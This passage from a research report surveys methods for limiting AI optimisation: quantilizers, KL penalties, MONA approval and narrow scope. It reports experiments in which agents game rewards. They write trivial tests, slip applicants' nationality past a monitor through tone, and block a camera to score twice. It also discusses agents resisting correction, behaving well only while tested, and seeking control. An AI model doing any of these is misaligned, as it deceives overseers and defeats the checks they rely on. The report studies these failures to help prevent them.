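A maximiser that compared 10,000 of these plans did no better than chance. A program that draws 10,000 plans and picks at random from the best 100 averages about 1.72. Drawing a million plans and picking from the best 10,000 gives the same result. Extra computing power therefore doesn't make the program do worse, as long as q, the fraction of plans it picks from, stays fixed.

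The drawback is that a quantilizer rarely does anything exceptional. If one plan in a million would solve a problem that nobody has solved, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. The bound also doesn't help much when the base has a small chance of causing enormous harm, because a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe can become one in 10,000.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.01 on three successive nights can make a sequence of three plans a million times as likely as in the base. Harm that builds up over several nights can therefore far exceed the limit for one night. Applying q once to plans for the whole winter restores the bound, but leaves much less room for improvement each night.

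Farquhar and colleagues add that choosing q and a suitable base is difficult. In a discussion of a Forethought post about risk-averse AI, one of the post's co-authors said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Sampling from an existing model and picking among the results is easy, but it doesn't train a network to quantilize by itself.

Researchers have tested a close relative. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and chooses one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. One setting controls how strongly the score counts, from not at all up to always taking the top answer. Khattar and colleagues applied this to their robot with 75 candidates. They report these results for the best of the settings they tried with each kind of error:

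| Error in the simulator | Safe completion: top score → soft choice | Violations: top score → soft choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Less optimisation improved both safety and results here, as the theorem about an intermediate level of optimisation would suggest. But the best setting differed between the three errors, and an engineer who doesn't know which error the simulator has won't know which setting to use. Soft choice also lacks the quantilizer's fixed cap, so a movement that is overrated enough can still take nearly all the probability.

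### Staying close to a base policy

Language-model developers often use a related method during reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e<sup>reward/β</sup> and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

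Suppose the base gives an ordinary answer with a reward of 1 in 99.9% of cases and an overrated answer with a reward of 6 in the other 0.1%. Training with a KL penalty of weight β = 1 raises the probability of the overrated answer to 13%. If the reward model gives that answer 11 instead of 6, the probability rises to 96%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it 10% of the time in both cases. The KL penalty therefore works well against modest errors in the reward but not against very large ones.

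Another problem with the penalty, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, is that KL divergence has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Training a coding assistant to write all its comments in French would move it a long way from its base model, while training it to occasionally leave out a security check might hardly move it at all. Developers can raise β when they notice bad behaviour, but that doesn't help with behaviour they can't detect.

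Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned in 2024 about using a learned model as the base. Developers would like the base to be a trusted person, but they have a model that predicts what such people do. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a careful predictor can't rule much out. It may assign a probability of one in 1,000 to sending every lorry to the same road, though no dispatcher would do it. An agent that always does this in such a situation incurs a penalty of about 6.9β, which is β times the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the action earns a high reward for a long time afterwards, the agent gains by bringing about the unfamiliar situation and taking the action despite the penalty.

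Cohen and his co-authors proved a version of this for idealised predictors and very capable agents. They also found signs of the effect when they fine-tuned a language model, though they accept that current systems are too weak to show it fully. Their proposed alternative, which is still theoretical, permits only actions that the predictor is confident a trusted person might take, and asks for help when it is unsure. The warning also applies to quantilizers whenever the trusted base is a trained model, because flaws in that model weaken the bound.

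### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The catastrophe theorem by Marklund and colleagues covers objectives that score outcomes. Developers can instead score the actions themselves, for example by training a system to imitate people. This gives the system no incentive to find a strange route to a high score, but developers lose the ability to reward outcomes they don't know how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer.

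Farquhar and colleagues propose a compromise called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward late in a task also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. MONA removes this link by giving each action only its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing what the action led to.

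The salt depot example from the start of the report shows how this can produce foresight. Gritting tonight costs 2,000, leaving the road untreated has an expected cost of 3,000, and the last load of salt is needed more tomorrow. A system that considers only tonight would grit. If an overseer who knows tomorrow's forecast charges 6,000 for using the salt, gritting costs 8,000 and the system saves the salt. The charge needn't be exact, since anything above 1,000 leads to the same choice.

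#### The experiments

In the first of three experiments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the problem was to recognise triangles with two equal sides, a program could pass ten tests on such triangles by always answering "true". The MONA agent received the same feedback and earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

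In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalised this. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationalities on otherwise identical applications, the MONA agent's decisions stayed as accurate as before, while the ordinary agent's became much less accurate.

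The third was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees this happen. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original researchers' released data. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the intended task in 99.9% of runs.

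#### Where approval fails

These results are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to evade a monitor, and that MONA can prevent this. But the tasks were designed to show the difference, and the two that used language models had only two steps each.

MONA doesn't stop exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Flattering the user also takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which gets harder as agents can do more in one step.

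The approval must also stay independent of outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. A company that adjusts its approval scores according to which actions worked is gradually returning to ordinary reinforcement learning.

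Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from small learned models. His best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his tests used one training run per setting. As Heath says, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot therefore shows that learned approval was not yet useful, but not whether it is safe.

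Even an overseer with good judgement can reject actions that are better than they look. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues show mathematically that MONA can do at least as well as an expert whose judgement supplies the approval, and can reach the best possible policy if the approval is perfect. They nevertheless advise against using it on current systems, where they think developers can still detect and repair most exploits.

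MONA also gives an agent less reason to resist correction, because disabling its off switch gets it no credit for the reward it would collect later. But the agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good, and it may have picked up longer-term aims from other parts of its training.

*Reward Function Design* discusses another way to judge plans by more than their results, which is to score each plan both on how well it achieves the goal and on whether people remain in control throughout. A system judged only on whether people end up in control could take over now and hand back power later. But the piece also predicts that powerful AI will care about the distant future in any case. A weighted sum of the two scores also has the weakness of any finite penalty, because a large enough gain on the goal could outweigh a loss of control.

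### Objectives that admit doubt

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. He starts from results in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Several principles that each seem compelling can together require future A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so no complete ranking satisfies them all.

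One response is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle of preferences must be left unranked. Leaving out only one doesn't work, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

The other response is to give each possible ranking a probability. On the company board from earlier, one majority prefers Leeds to York, another York to Hull, and a third Hull to Leeds. Any ranking of the three cities overrules at least one majority, so the three majorities' probabilities of being overruled add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a third or more. In a cycle of n principles, at least one is overruled with probability 1/n or more.

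An optimiser with gaps in its ranking needs a rule for handling them. It could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, or ask a person. Suppose the council can say only that each wash-off does between 0 and 3,000 worth of damage. Gritting on a wash-off night then costs between 2,000 and 5,000. Whatever the damage within that range, the system can grit when the chance of ice is above 0.5 and leave the road when it is below 0.2. Between those values, the better choice depends on the damage, so the system asks an official. If the chance of ice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, it asks on 60% of wash-off nights. Narrowing the range of damage to between 1,000 and 2,000 cuts this to 20%.

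That is the main drawback of the approach. It is also its main weakness under pressure, because an official who is tired of being asked can narrow the range without learning anything new about the river.

When a system assigns probabilities to different rankings, Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action's lead is large enough, and ask for supervision otherwise. This rule ignores how much better or worse an action could be. An action with a 95% chance of being better by 100 and a 5% chance of being worse by 10,000 has a large lead, yet it loses 405 on average. Taking the sizes of gains and losses into account fixes this, but it gives the system a single expected utility again, so the system will rarely find two options impossible to compare. It may still ask for information, as the robot does in an assistance game.

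An agent's uncertainty also covers only the objectives someone included, so if they all omit fish, that uncertainty won't stop the agent from taking an action that kills them. Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. But an agent that is unsure which of ten goals is right could still see that more computers would help with all ten.

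Practical tests so far cover parts of the idea. The experiments that train agents to be neutral between run lengths are an attempt to create one particular gap in the agents' preferences. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests another form of doubt with language models on mathematics and reasoning problems. It subtracts a penalty from an answer's estimated reward when that estimate is uncertain. If the penalty equals the uncertainty, an answer that scores 6 with an uncertainty of 4 falls to 2, below an answer that scores 3 with an uncertainty of 0.5, which falls to 2.5. The penalty targets overrated answers more directly than staying close to a base policy does, but it misses errors the system makes with confidence.

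### Narrow scope

A designer can also limit the task, the resources and the time an optimiser has, as Google did with its cooling controller.

Giving an agent a limited goal doesn't always limit what it does. Eckersley cites Nick Bostrom's example of an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can keep raising its probability of success slightly by recounting them with more and more equipment. Eckersley thinks designers could probably avoid this by rounding off the probability or adding a small penalty for each further action. If a recount raises the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, a penalty of 0.001 is enough to stop it.

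The same small penalty wouldn't protect the off switch in the earlier example, which would need a penalty above 0.1. A modest goal can therefore still conflict with correction if interruption is likely. Removing the system's access to the switch is more reliable than penalising the system for using it.

Limiting how far ahead an agent looks has some experimental support. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied how many future steps the agent was trained to consider. When the approval scores were poor, an agent with a short horizon often failed at the task. A longer horizon helped, but when it was long enough, the agent learned to cheat by blocking the camera. Some horizons in between gave good results without any cheating. The researchers could find those horizons because they knew what cheating looked like, which someone training an agent on unfamiliar work might not know.

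In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in the journal *Science* that governments should enforce a limit of this kind on long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. They argued that nobody can test a sufficiently capable agent of this type both safely and informatively, because an agent that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well until it is over, and a test that offers a real opportunity to escape human control is itself dangerous. They therefore wanted governments to bar developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability and to strictly control the resources needed to build them.

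The argument about testing is strong for an agent that already has long-term goals and understands its situation, but the definition is harder to apply. A company could train a model only on hour-long tasks, then let users restart it every morning with yesterday's notes and the same goal for the year. The combined system would pursue a long-term plan, although nobody had trained it to. Short horizons aren't always safe either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days. But a legal limit, unlike any technical method, would spare a company that keeps its agents short-sighted from having to compete with companies that don't.

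### Limits under competition

Nearly all these methods have a setting that someone can loosen, such as q, β, the planning horizon or the list of permitted actions. Loosening it usually raises the measured score immediately, but any harm may stay hidden. In the MONA programming experiment, the agent with ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA agent but wrote worse programs, so a company that compared them by reward would have chosen the worse one.

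Owners face less competitive pressure to remove a limit when it improves results that customers can see. The robot that chose less sharply completed more tasks safely, so its owner would have no reason to remove the limit once somebody had measured this. Limits that mainly prevent rare disasters are likely to last only where regulators, insurers or customers insist on them, as aviation authorities do for collision avoidance. The table compares the methods on each of the main risks.

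| Approach | Omitted considerations | Stronger search | Resistance to correction | Effect of competition to delegate more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints | Protect only what someone listed | Finds more actions that wrongly look safe | Blocked only if the constraints cover it and the predictions are right | Limits loosen unless an outside body enforces them |
| Quantilizer | Hidden cost at most 1/q times the base's | Does little harm to a single decision while q is fixed | Stays rare if it is rare in the base, but less reliably over many decisions | Strong pressure to reduce q |
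| Penalty for leaving a base policy | Helps if errors in the reward are modest | Large errors can overwhelm the penalty | Depends on the base, and may fail in new situations | Strong pressure to reduce β |
| Approval of actions | Covers what the overseer foresees | Prevents many exploits that need several steps, but not those that need one | Removes the direct reward for protecting future rewards | Strong pressure to train on outcomes again |
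| Uncertain objectives | Cover what at least one candidate objective includes | Still exploits errors that all the candidates share | Defers in unclear cases, with no guarantee in others | People narrow the doubt to avoid being asked |
| Narrow scope | Limits how much the system can damage | Has fewer actions to search | Reliable if the system can't affect its own controls | Scope widens in small steps, each with a visible benefit |
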